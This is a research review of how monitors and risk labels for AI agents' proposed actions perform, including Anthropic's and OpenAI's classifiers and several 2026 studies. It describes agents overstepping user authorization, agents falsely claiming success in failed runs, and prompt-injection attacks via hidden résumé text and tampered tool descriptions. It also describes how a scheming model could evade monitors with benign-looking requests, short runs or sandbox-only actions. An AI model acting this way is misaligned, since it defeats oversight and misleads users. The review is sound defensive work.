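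Withholding tool output can also deprive the classifier of information it needs. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent searched the jobs on a computing cluster and chose the one with the most similar name. Without the search output, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job number there or made it up. Anthropic accepts this loss in return for better protection against prompt injection. Information can also be missing for `python cleanup.py`. If the agent wrote the script during the session, the record includes it, because writing it was a tool call. If the script was already in the repository, its contents would appear only in tool output, which Anthropic removes.

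A monitor that sees only an agent's actions will miss a harmful plan revealed in the agent's private reasoning if the action itself looks harmless. Both companies treat monitoring the reasoning as a complement to checking actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Codex's monitor does not protect against a scheming model, since such a model could write a request that looks benign. It could also act inside the sandbox, where the monitor does not check anything. For example, deleting an uncommitted file in a folder the agent may edit needs no approval, so it never reaches the monitor.

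Part of this conflict may be avoidable. Hossain and colleagues' recorder observes what tools read and wrote, but it passes on facts such as "this file derives from that one", which leave an attacker little room for persuasion. The classifier could use such facts to recover some of the missing context without reading the raw output. But someone would have to build the recorder for every tool, and the results with an incomplete log suggest that gaps in its records would be a serious problem.

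### Alarms on unusual behavior

A statistical alarm models an agent's normal behavior and signals when the agent departs from it. Unlike the methods described so far, it doesn't require any idea of which actions are dangerous. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) built such an alarm for agents that operate a desktop computer and tested it on 361 tasks. The agent completed 290 of them and failed 71.

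At every step, CURA computes a score from six signals. They include the amount of text the agent produces, how surprising the next screen is and how often its recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles". CURA adds up the scores with a method called CUSUM, which engineers have used since the 1950s to detect gradual changes in a process:

```
W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + S(t) − 0.5)
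```

Here, *S(t)* is the score for the current step and *W(t)* is the running total. Ordinary steps bring the total back toward zero, while a series of odd ones makes it climb. At the setting Kumar and colleagues emphasize, the alarm sounds when the total reaches about 17. If every step scored 2, the total would grow by 1.5 per step and the alarm would sound on the twelfth step. The researchers chose the threshold using only successful runs, to be 95% confident that at most 10% of such runs would trigger false alarms.

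The alarm caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and gave false alarms on 6.6% of the successful runs. In a stricter test on runs not used to set the threshold, it caught 41% of the failures, while an alarm that only counted the agent's output caught 34%.

These are failures to complete a task, which is different from taking a dangerous action. An agent that runs `git reset --hard` quickly and confidently at its third step gives CURA almost nothing to detect. The alarm caught 61% of failures in tasks that involved several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time, but none in document and media-player tasks, where it tended to finish quickly and wrongly report success. Kumar and colleagues make no claim about agents that try to avoid detection, since such an agent could keep its runs short and leave out the telltale phrases. The threshold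 also does not carry over from one agent to another. When they gave the agent a stronger planning model, the false alarm rate tripled.

CURA's data also suggest that an agent's words are more useful to a monitor as evidence of a problem than as reassurance. In 64 of the 71 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming success, so its final report gave almost no warning. But 59 of the failed runs (83%) contained phrases that signaled trouble along the way, compared with 131 of the 290 successful ones (45%). A monitor could therefore count signs of trouble and ignore claims of success.

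An alarm like this could alert a reviewer that the agent has been behaving oddly for the last 20 steps, which is a reason to read the next proposal more carefully. But it cannot mark which part of the proposal is dangerous.

### Predicting consequences

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict what a series of actions will lead to. In the paper's example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it. Each step can look routine, but together they publish a confidential document.

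DreamGuard is a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the session in a fixed amount of memory. Given a proposal, it predicts what the summary would look like after the action and derives two scores from the prediction. One estimates whether this action would itself do harm, and the other whether the session is moving toward harm. During training, Lin and colleagues gave partial credit for warnings in the steps before a harmful action, with more credit the closer the step was. At run time, DreamGuard averages the second score over recent steps and over the longer past, then combines the results with the first score. Leaving out the weights, the combination is:

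```
risk = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)
```

Three weak signals of 0.3 each give a combined risk of about 0.66, so evidence that is too weak at any one step can add up. A high score for immediate harm blocks the action, and a high combined risk puts it on hold.

DreamGuard was trained on agent sessions from a collection called SafetyDrift. On new sessions from that collection, it caught 96.3% of the harmful ones and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe ones. Every false alarm rate in that comparison is a multiple of 1/27, so 3.7% probably means one false alarm among 27 safe sessions. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, it caught 74% to 77% of harmful sessions and raised false alarms on 9.8% to 29.4% of safe ones. The highest false alarm rate was on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating the thresholds for each new setting, which seems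 necessary.

The prediction step appears to reduce false alarms. When the researchers removed it and scored the current state instead, the false alarm rate on one of the benchmarks rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, while the catch rate stayed about the same. DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check, compared with five to seven seconds for a rival that relies on a language model's reasoning.

Its output would be hard to use in an approval prompt, however. The network predicts a list of numbers, so a reviewer wouldn't learn from it that a confidential file is about to become public. On SafetyDrift, its first warning came an average of 3.6 steps before the harmful action. A gate can use that lead time, but a reviewer might see only a held request to move a file between folders and find no reason to refuse it.

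### Turning findings into a risk level

Whatever method a monitor uses, it still has to turn what it finds into a label. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, use a five-level scale that combines reversibility, scope and the sensitivity of the data:

1. Safe: reads only, with no side effects and no sensitive data.
2. Low: minor actions that someone can reverse, or access to personal data that is not sensitive.
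3. Medium: access to sensitive data, or changes that persist.
4. High: irreversible actions, or actions that affect security controls or system-level permissions.
5. Critical: large-scale harm, intrusion into a system or severe loss of privacy.

Li and colleagues rate whole tools rather than individual calls, which is reasonable for deciding which tools to offer an agent. Their ratings would not work for approval prompts, because a tool that runs shell commands would get the same rating for `npm test` as for `git reset --hard`.

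Even whole tools are hard to rate consistently. Three language models labeled 6,108 tools, and the researchers settled the larger disagreements themselves. A human expert who independently rated 150 of the tools chose the same level for 60.0% and came within one level for 77.3%. Most of the larger gaps involved tools with loosely described access to personal, financial or health data, which the expert rated as riskier.

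Applied to single actions, the scale gives different answers depending on facts that a monitor has to find out first:

| Action | With harmless facts | With harmful facts |
|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | No uncommitted edits: level 1 | Three files with uncommitted edits: level 4 |
| `git push` | The team's private repository: level 3 | A public repository, with customer records in the commits: level 5 |
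| Email `report.csv` to the auditor | Summary totals: level 4 | Raw invoice rows: level 4 or 5 |

A look-up changes the risk level of the reset and the push a lot. It hardly changes the email's level, because an email can't be recalled from another company's inbox, and the scale rates irreversible actions as high risk whatever they contain. But the contents matter here, because the user asked for the totals and ruled out the raw rows. If the reviewer saw only "level 4" whichever file was attached, she couldn't tell which one she was about to send.

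## How often are the labels wrong?

Published estimates of the share of dangerous actions that Claude Code's classifier misses range from about 6% to 81%. The classifier changed between some of the tests, but most of the spread comes from how the testers chose their cases and what they counted as dangerous. These tests measured the classifier as a gate that blocks actions. If the same model labeled proposals for a reviewer instead, it would flag the actions it now blocks and fail to flag the dangerous ones it now misses, so the same rates would apply to its labels.

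### Anthropic's figures at launch

When it introduced auto mode in March 2026, Anthropic published error rates on three sets of actions:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage rechecks only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can only remove flags. It cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 but raised the share of missed overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

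Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because the agent had really tried to take these actions. But it represents only nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In Anthropic's later experiment with paid testers, people did worst on the commands that the classifier also missed. If that holds more generally, testing the classifier only on dangers that people noticed understates how often it misses them.

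The classifier missed fewer of the synthetic attempts to send data out, even though many of them used obfuscation. One likely reason is that these cases rarely depend on whether the user consented, which the classifier judges badly. Few users say anything that sounds like permission to send a password to a stranger.

The 0.4% false alarm rate is based on 10,000 calls from Anthropic employees. Anthropic does not say whether these include file reads and project edits, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. If they do, the false alarm rate among the commands the classifier checks is higher than 0.4%.

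Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 checks has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm if errors are independent. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and offers this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that percentage if sessions there typically involve about 25 checks. Someone would have to check how many of the blocks were right to know whether the classifier is catching real problems.

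### What a flag means when danger is rare

Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on the base rate as well as on the two error rates:

```
precision = (base rate × catch rate) /
            (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)
```

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 proposals are dangerous, a base rate of 0.1%. With Anthropic's launch figures, the flags would look like this:

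| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposals flagged, of 10 | about 9 | about 8 |
| Safe proposals flagged, of 9,990 | about 849 | about 40 |
| Precision | 1% | 17% |

Even with both stages, about five out of six flags would be false, which could lead a reviewer to dismiss them. With the first stage alone, the reviewer would have to read about 800 more false flags to catch one more dangerous proposal.

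The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is an assumption in this example. The precision of the full pipeline would be 68% if 1% of proposals were dangerous, but only 2% if 0.01% were. The two error rates also come from different datasets, one of ordinary work and one of selected overeager actions. Both rates might be higher or lower if the same classifier were run on a single stream of proposals.

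When dangerous proposals are this rare, reducing false alarms improves precision more than catching the last few dangerous proposals. If the full pipeline caught all ten, its precision would rise only from 17% to 20%. If it still caught eight but raised half as many false alarms, its precision would rise to 29%. The two missed proposals still matter, because either could do more harm than all the false alarms together.

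### Synthetic attacks

For the re-test that Anthropic reported in August 2026, Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It withheld one set of attacks from Anthropic. On that set, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

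The improvement on attacks Anthropic had never seen is good evidence that the changes did more than fix the examples Apollo had shared. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Anthropic does not report a false alarm rate for the strengthened classifier, so some of the gain may come from blocking more actions overall.

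Trębacz and colleagues reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's monitor for Codex denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, including unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. Anthropic's monitor caught 83% of the 52 actions in its test, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. OpenAI generated its cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones, while Anthropic collected its cases from real sessions.

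Trębacz and colleagues report that the monitor caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data to an outside server. Including the remaining categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, lowers the catch rate to 90.2%. The team says the monitor mostly allowed the extra cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. This may well be right, but the difference of nine percentage points then depends on where someone draws the line for "serious".

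OpenAI measured false alarms on real requests that users had approved. The monitor approved 99.1% of them, which suggests a false alarm rate of 0.9% if the users were always right. Some of the denials may have been correct, because people approve prompts readily and these users probably made some mistakes. The rates apply only to requests to act outside the sandbox. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without any check. The monitor checked the other 720 and denied 7.

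Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried prompt injections on both products in July 2026, running 72 scenarios ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.83% in Auto-review mode, so Auto-review prevented about 70% of the successes. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 99.3% catch rate on OpenAI's own cases, because Trajectory Labs counted only attacks that had already fooled the agent, and some harmful actions may never have reached the monitor. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

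None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with permission checks switched off, so the classifier had almost no attacks left to stop. The result is therefore mainly evidence about the agents rather than the classifier.

### The test with an 81% miss rate

The highest miss rate comes from an independent test of auto mode. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts for routine work on servers and code repositories. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left the exact target, the extent of the change or the risk unclear. According to a summary in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the agent had to clean up branches or build artifacts, cancel jobs, or restart services. An action counted as dangerous if it went beyond what the user had authorized.

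The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the classifier failed to stop 81.0% of the dangerous ones. The counts in Machine Heart's summary, combined with the rates that Ji and colleagues report, give the full breakdown:

| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Checked and allowed | 64 | 47 |
| File edits that the classifier never checked | 51 | 42 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

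Nearly half of the misses were file edits inside the project folder. Agents often edited files directly when the command-line tool they expected was missing. This happened most in the artifact cleanup tasks, where the miss rate was 92.9%. A direct edit can change which job runs or which server a program contacts, so being able to revert it later may not be enough. These edits would probably be less common on a system that had those tools.

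The miss rate is still 70.3% without the file edits. Of the actions it checked, the classifier blocked 30% of the dangerous ones and 32% of the safe ones, so a block in this test did not indicate whether the user had authorized the action.

The classifier seems to have reacted to how alarming an action looked. Machine Heart reports that the miss rate fell from 94.4% to 77.6% as the prompts went from a single object to a broad selection, and that the false alarm rate rose from 9.2% in low-risk environments to 34.8% in high-risk ones. Such a classifier can miss an unauthorized action that doesn't look dramatic, such as a careful deletion of the wrong branch, and flag a large deletion that the user wanted.

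This fits Anthropic's account of its misses, most of which involved reading too much permission into something the user had said. Some of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions were cases of this kind, as were almost all of the prompts by Ji and colleagues. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 17% and 81% to "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction", which seems right. The lower figure is probably a better guide for a programmer who gives precise instructions, and the higher one is a warning for someone who types "clean up the old jobs" on a shared cluster.

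The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the state of repositories. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), another benchmark for decisions about agent actions, points out that the test evaluates one product's gate and does not compare models. The test therefore does not show whether Codex's monitor would have done better.

### Harm that the command does not show

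Some labels are wrong because the text of a command doesn't show everything the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and compiles a program again. It can also delete the source code and the Git history, depending on the contents of a file called the Makefile.

To measure how well monitors handle such cases, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A monitor that relies on the text of the command can't tell the twins apart.

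Without a monitor, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% did, a difference that could be due to chance at this sample size. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the safe twins. On 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark whose dangers include leaked credentials and weakened security, 19.7% ended in harm without a monitor and 14.8% with auto mode. The agent sometimes avoided the harm without any help, so these harm rates are not miss rates.

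The numbers also don't measure auto mode as customers use it. Both of its stages ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company. The runs without a monitor ran the agent with a different program, which could account for part of the difference.

Wu and colleagues' own monitor, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the system before approving it. It records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. If it refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. The researchers gave the same language model different information and repeated the test with the hidden dangers:

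| What the model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command and the session record | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without evidence of the effects, the model prevented most of the harm by blocking commands broadly, including most of the harmless ones. Adding predicted effects made it safer but did not make it more selective. It could separate the dangerous tools from the harmless ones only when it was given the observed effects. An annotation based on observed effects could also give the reviewer a fact she can check, such as "this command replaces `src/app.js` with a single comment".

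The test suits Caper well because every hidden danger changes a file, which shows up when files are compared before and after. Caper's advantage was smaller on SABER's more varied tasks. When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. They did not test attackers who know about Caper and write a tool that does no harm until it runs outside the isolated copy. Caper cannot undo a sent message or a payment, so it has to block or simulate these during the trial run.

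### Three-level labels for web pages

The monitors so far return "allow" or "block". Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, tested labels closer to the ones a reviewer would see. They collected 4,939 actions on 193 websites, such as clicking a particular button, and had trained annotators sort them into three levels:

- SAFE actions have trivial effects that the user can immediately undo, such as typing a review without submitting it.
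- LOW actions have minor, reversible consequences for the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart.
- HIGH actions have significant or irreversible consequences, or may affect other people. Examples are sending an email and deleting an account.

Annotators could change a label after seeing what an action did, and three reviewers checked the results. The monitor had to choose the risk level from a screenshot or a text description of the page.

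The leading general models that Zheng and colleagues tried, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, chose the right level less than 60% of the time on average and recognized fewer than 60% of the HIGH actions. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The pattern of errors may have lasted longer. Reasoning models were more accurate overall than comparable models without extended reasoning, but they tended to rate the most serious actions too low. Depending on the test set and the type of input, o3 correctly labeled only 26% to 51% of HIGH actions. GPT-4o-mini tended to rate actions too high. In one test it correctly labeled 78% of HIGH actions but only 6.5% of LOW ones. Its higher catch rate for HIGH actions doesn't make it the better monitor, because its labels hardly distinguished sending an email from adding an item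 to a cart.

Zheng and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on part of the data. Its average accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and its catch rate for HIGH actions from 20% to 76%. The results differed between test sets:

| Test set | Accuracy before and after training | HIGH actions recognized before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely visited websites | 26.6% → 84.6% | 14.0% → 86.0% |
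| Social and entertainment sites, absent from training | 38.3% → 75.2% | 22.3% → 66.8% |
| New websites of familiar kinds | 42.8% → 87.8% | 21.1% → 90.2% |
| New actions on familiar websites | 39.0% → 86.7% | 20.2% → 83.2% |

Specialized training helps, but the trained model still missed a third of the HIGH actions on kinds of site absent from its training data. Zheng and colleagues consider even a 95% catch rate unacceptable for payments and legal commitments, because one risky action in 20 would get through.

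Some wrong labels do more damage than others. If a user has chosen to approve both LOW and HIGH actions, she still gets a prompt, though a misleading one, when the monitor wrongly marks an email as LOW, but she gets no prompt if it marks the email as SAFE. Common false alarms included clicking "Checkout", which often just opens the next page, and filling in fields of a passport application before submitting it. The models based these labels on the wording on the page, without information about what the click would do.

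### Disagreement about what is risky

A monitor's error rate is measured against people's judgments of what is dangerous, and people disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), three reviewers sorted 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult, into safe, needing approval, or blocked. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

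```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement on 40% of the cases, a kappa of 0.52 means the reviewers agreed on about 71%. Researchers usually call a kappa of 0.52 moderate agreement.

Turan's three reviewers were language models told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict, compliance-minded reviewer. The cautious and strict ones agreed fairly well (0.71), while the pragmatic one agreed less with either (0.42 and 0.47). The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. Some of this disagreement was built in, because Turan told the models to differ in their tolerance for risk. Real programmers on one team might agree more because they share habits and rules, or less because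 they know different things about the system. A human expert checked Li and colleagues' tool ratings, but that check doesn't show which is more likely, because language models had produced most of the labels that the expert's were compared with.

Error rates are harder to interpret when reasonable people disagree about the right label. The majority verdict of Turan's model reviewers matched the reference labels, which were Turan's own judgments, for 74% of the actions. A monitor that always gave the majority verdict would therefore be scored as wrong on 26%. Some of those would be real mistakes, but in other cases a reasonable person might have agreed with the monitor. A small difference in error rate between two monitors on such a dataset may reflect only how closely each matches Turan's personal tolerance for risk.

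Turan also had a language model give the ambiguous actions a risk score from 0 to 100, while fixed rules scored the clear ones. On this difficult set, catching every dangerous action required flagging nearly all the safe ones too. A stronger model improved the results only slightly.

### Calibrated scores and guarantees

A monitor that produces a risk score can show the reviewer that score instead of just a label. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the proposed actions are dangerous. For example, about 20% of the actions with a score of 20% should turn out to be dangerous.

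A well-calibrated monitor can still be bad at telling dangerous proposals from safe ones. If 0.1% of proposals are dangerous, a monitor that gives every proposal a score of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the dangerous ones. Similarly, about 20% of the proposals that a calibrated monitor scores at 20% are dangerous, but the score doesn't identify which ones.

Calibration can also fail when the monitor moves from a test to real use. Suppose a developer calibrates the scores on a dataset in which half of the proposals are dangerous, and a proposal gets 90%. The odds of danger are then 9 to 1. If the monitor's evidence is just as strong in real use but only 0.1% of proposals are dangerous, the starting odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1:

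```
odds in real use = 9 × (1 / 999) ≈ 0.009
```

The probability of danger is now about 0.9%, although the screen still shows 90%. To correct the score, the developer needs at least a rough estimate of the real base rate.

Conformal methods offer a guarantee that holds even if the scores are badly calibrated. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies one to agents that operate a mobile phone. A model gives each proposed tap or swipe a risk score. The action runs if its score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider or stop.

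The user chooses a risk budget, α, and the method sets the threshold from *n* past proposals whose outcomes are known. It picks the highest threshold that satisfies this condition:

```
(harmful past actions that would have run + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α
```

In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, *n* was 1,075 and the budget was 5%. The threshold could therefore let at most 52 harmful actions run, because (52 + 1)/(1,075 + 1) is just under 5% and one more harmful action would put it just over. If new proposals resemble the past ones, the expected share of proposals that are harmful and run without intervention is at most 5%. This limit still holds if the risk model is poor, but the threshold has to be lower, so the system interrupts the user more often.

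Feng and colleagues' formula counts the harmful actions that run as a share of all proposals, including those the monitor stopped. They write that with a budget of 1%, on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but the share among actions that run can be higher. If the monitor stops 500 of 1,000 proposals and 10 of the 500 that run are harmful, the system meets the 1% budget even though 2% of the actions that ran were harmful.

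The guarantee does not set a minimum catch rate either. If only 0.1% of proposals are dangerous, an agent with no monitor stays within a budget of 1%. The monitor has to catch most dangerous proposals only when the budget is well below the base rate, and checking such a small budget takes many labeled examples. With a budget of 0.01%, the "+ 1" in the formula means that a developer needs at least 9,999 past proposals before any threshold can qualify.

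The condition that new proposals resemble past ones, which statisticians call exchangeability, is also hard to meet. An app update can change what a button does, an attacker can look for actions that score low, and steps within a session depend on one another. Feng and colleagues try to limit these problems by keeping related steps together when they divide the data and by giving more weight to past examples from the apps people currently use. These corrections help when someone can measure the change in advance, which is usually impossible for a new attack.

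Finally, the budget limits average harm, not how often the system interrupts the user. On the public MobileRisk benchmark, CORA caught 76.5% of the dangerous cases and raised false alarms on 53.9% of the safe ones. Even with a valid guarantee about average harm, the system could still interrupt more than half of a user's harmless requests.

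## Do labels and warnings improve approval decisions?

No published experiment appears to compare people who see a monitor's risk labels when deciding whether to approve an agent's proposed actions with people who see the same proposals unlabeled. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, everyone saw the approval prompt without labels.

The evidence comes from related experiments and from records of how programmers respond to automated comments on their code. It suggests that specific facts about an action help people decide, while general warnings and reassuring marks can raise people's confidence more than their accuracy.

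### Evidence without a verdict

Hossain and colleagues, who built the lineage-tracking monitor, also studied what a reviewer should see. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval interfaces. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or refused 12 proposals involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Six of the 12 broke a restriction the user had set. Each interface showed more than the one before, except the last, which rearranged the same facts:

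- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The second interface added the exact arguments.
- The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
- The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the log but organized them around the effect of the action.

| Interface | Harmful proposals approved, of 120 | Legitimate proposals approved, of 120 | Comprehension questions right | Median time per decision |
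|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

For the email to the auditor, the ledger quotes the user's restriction at the top, followed by the history of `report.csv` and the exact transfer the agent proposes. The reviewer sees the consequence just above the buttons: the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows", and sending it would pass it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries behind that statement.

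None of the four interfaces showed a risk level or a verdict. Even with the ledger, the volunteers had to compare the effect with the restriction themselves. The study therefore tested assembled evidence, and it doesn't show what a red "high risk" label would do.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger, which rearranged the evidence. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences in the tasks and their order, the ledger's reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. Rearranging the evidence may therefore have made no difference to what people approved. It probably did save time, about five seconds per decision, although the interval for that estimate only just excludes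 zero.

Some of the fall in unsafe approvals reflects greater caution. In signal detection terms, the volunteers with the ledger were better at telling harmful proposals from legitimate ones (a sensitivity of about 1.77, against 1.26 with the conventional prompt), and they also needed less evidence before refusing (a criterion of 0.19, against 0.75). If only the criterion had changed, they would have caught about 67% of the harmful proposals instead of 76%, and refused 21% of the legitimate ones instead of 14%. The calculation is rough because it pools the decisions of 20 people per interface.

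The bigger problem in applying these results to everyday use is that half of the proposals were harmful. Volunteers with the conventional prompt caught 45% of them, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, who met one dangerous command in a whole session. If the volunteers' rates held for 1,000 proposals of which 10 were harmful, a reviewer using the ledger would stop about three more harmful proposals than one using the conventional prompt. She would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and spend about nine hours on her decisions instead of four and a half. Even this estimate may be optimistic, because people read less carefully when danger is rare. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and want future studies to vary how common they are.

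The ledger seemed to help most in 12-step workflows, where people approved 13 of 60 harmful proposals with it and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a file that passed through several others, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. These groups are small and overlap, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance.

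### Warnings about the agent

A warning is much easier to produce than a ledger. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of warning on 303 people in HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace where an attacker has compromised the agent. Each participant did three of nine tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to choose the best candidate from a set of résumés, one of which contains hidden instructions to the agent. In another, the agent compares taxi fares, but a tampered tool description makes it add $10 to a competitor's price. After each task, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

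Of the participants who saw a disclaimer once, at the start, 8.6% noticed something. The rate was 20.0% among those who saw a small icon and reminder beside every response, and 25.0% among those who had to acknowledge a dialog that interrupted them when the output was suspicious. The study's headline figure is the 8.6% rate under the weakest warning, while the rate across all three groups was 14.1%. Every group got a warning, so the study can't show how much a disclaimer helps compared with nothing.

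The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes. The method description says there were about 100 people in each group, but the results tables list 183, 60 and 60. With either set of numbers, the gap between the disclaimer and the dialog is too large for chance to explain easily, but the gap between the reminder and the dialog is not.

A more serious problem is that every task contained an attack and an answer of "unsure" counted as noticing it, so a warning that made people vaguely suspicious of everything would have scored well. Some of the gain was probably real, because more people could also say correctly what the attack was. With the disclaimer 2.7% could, and with the dialog apparently 17.2% could, though the paper describes these two figures differently in different places.

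Among people who missed the attack, those who had seen the reminder or the dialog often reported trusting agents more afterwards. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was well built and protecting them, rather than as a reason to check its work. The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out everyone who noticed the attack, and a stronger warning changes which people miss it. Still, it is a reason not to judge a warning by whether users like it. In the dialog group, people who missed the attack rated the experience as more pleasant than those who noticed it did.

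The interrupting dialog worked much better on some tasks than on others:

| Task | Noticed with the disclaimer | Noticed with the dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answering a question from a web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Comparing transport prices | 7.9% | 15% |
| Handling email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. In the cover letters, the attack changed "University" to "Universität", which anyone can see once they look. Users would have to look up the real taxi fare to discover that the one they were shown was false. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the effort of checking within a task, and the tasks differed in other ways. If the group with the dialog had 60 people, only about 20 of them did each task, so 15% is about three people.

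This suggests that a warning in an approval prompt should include the information needed to check it. "This command is irreversible" interrupts the programmer but leaves her to work out what she would lose. If the warning also listed the three files with unsaved edits, she could check in a few seconds.

Technical expertise did not seem to make up for a weak warning. Li and colleagues report that technical professionals noticed fewer attacks than other participants in all three groups, which they call the "Expert's Paradox". But the differences are small. With the disclaimer, roughly 5 of 69 professionals and 11 of 114 others noticed an attack, which is compatible with no difference.

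*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a larger experiment that did include people who saw no label. Its 2,610 participants talked to a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. Some saw a banner above the chat, and one version warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The researchers had planned for 700 people in each of four groups, enough to detect a small effect. The banner stayed the same whatever the chatbot wrote, so it resembles the HAT-Lab disclaimer more than a risk annotation on a particular command.

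*Safety Nudges* (2026) is closer in form because it shows chatbot users the finding of an automatic audit during the conversation. But it measures the effect by whether the user's next message questions the chatbot, and users have no proposed action to approve.

### Marks on the agent's record

Many agents also show a trace, a running record of their steps and the reasons they give for them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can use a trace to find errors. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

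With the ordinary trace, people missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed the estimate.

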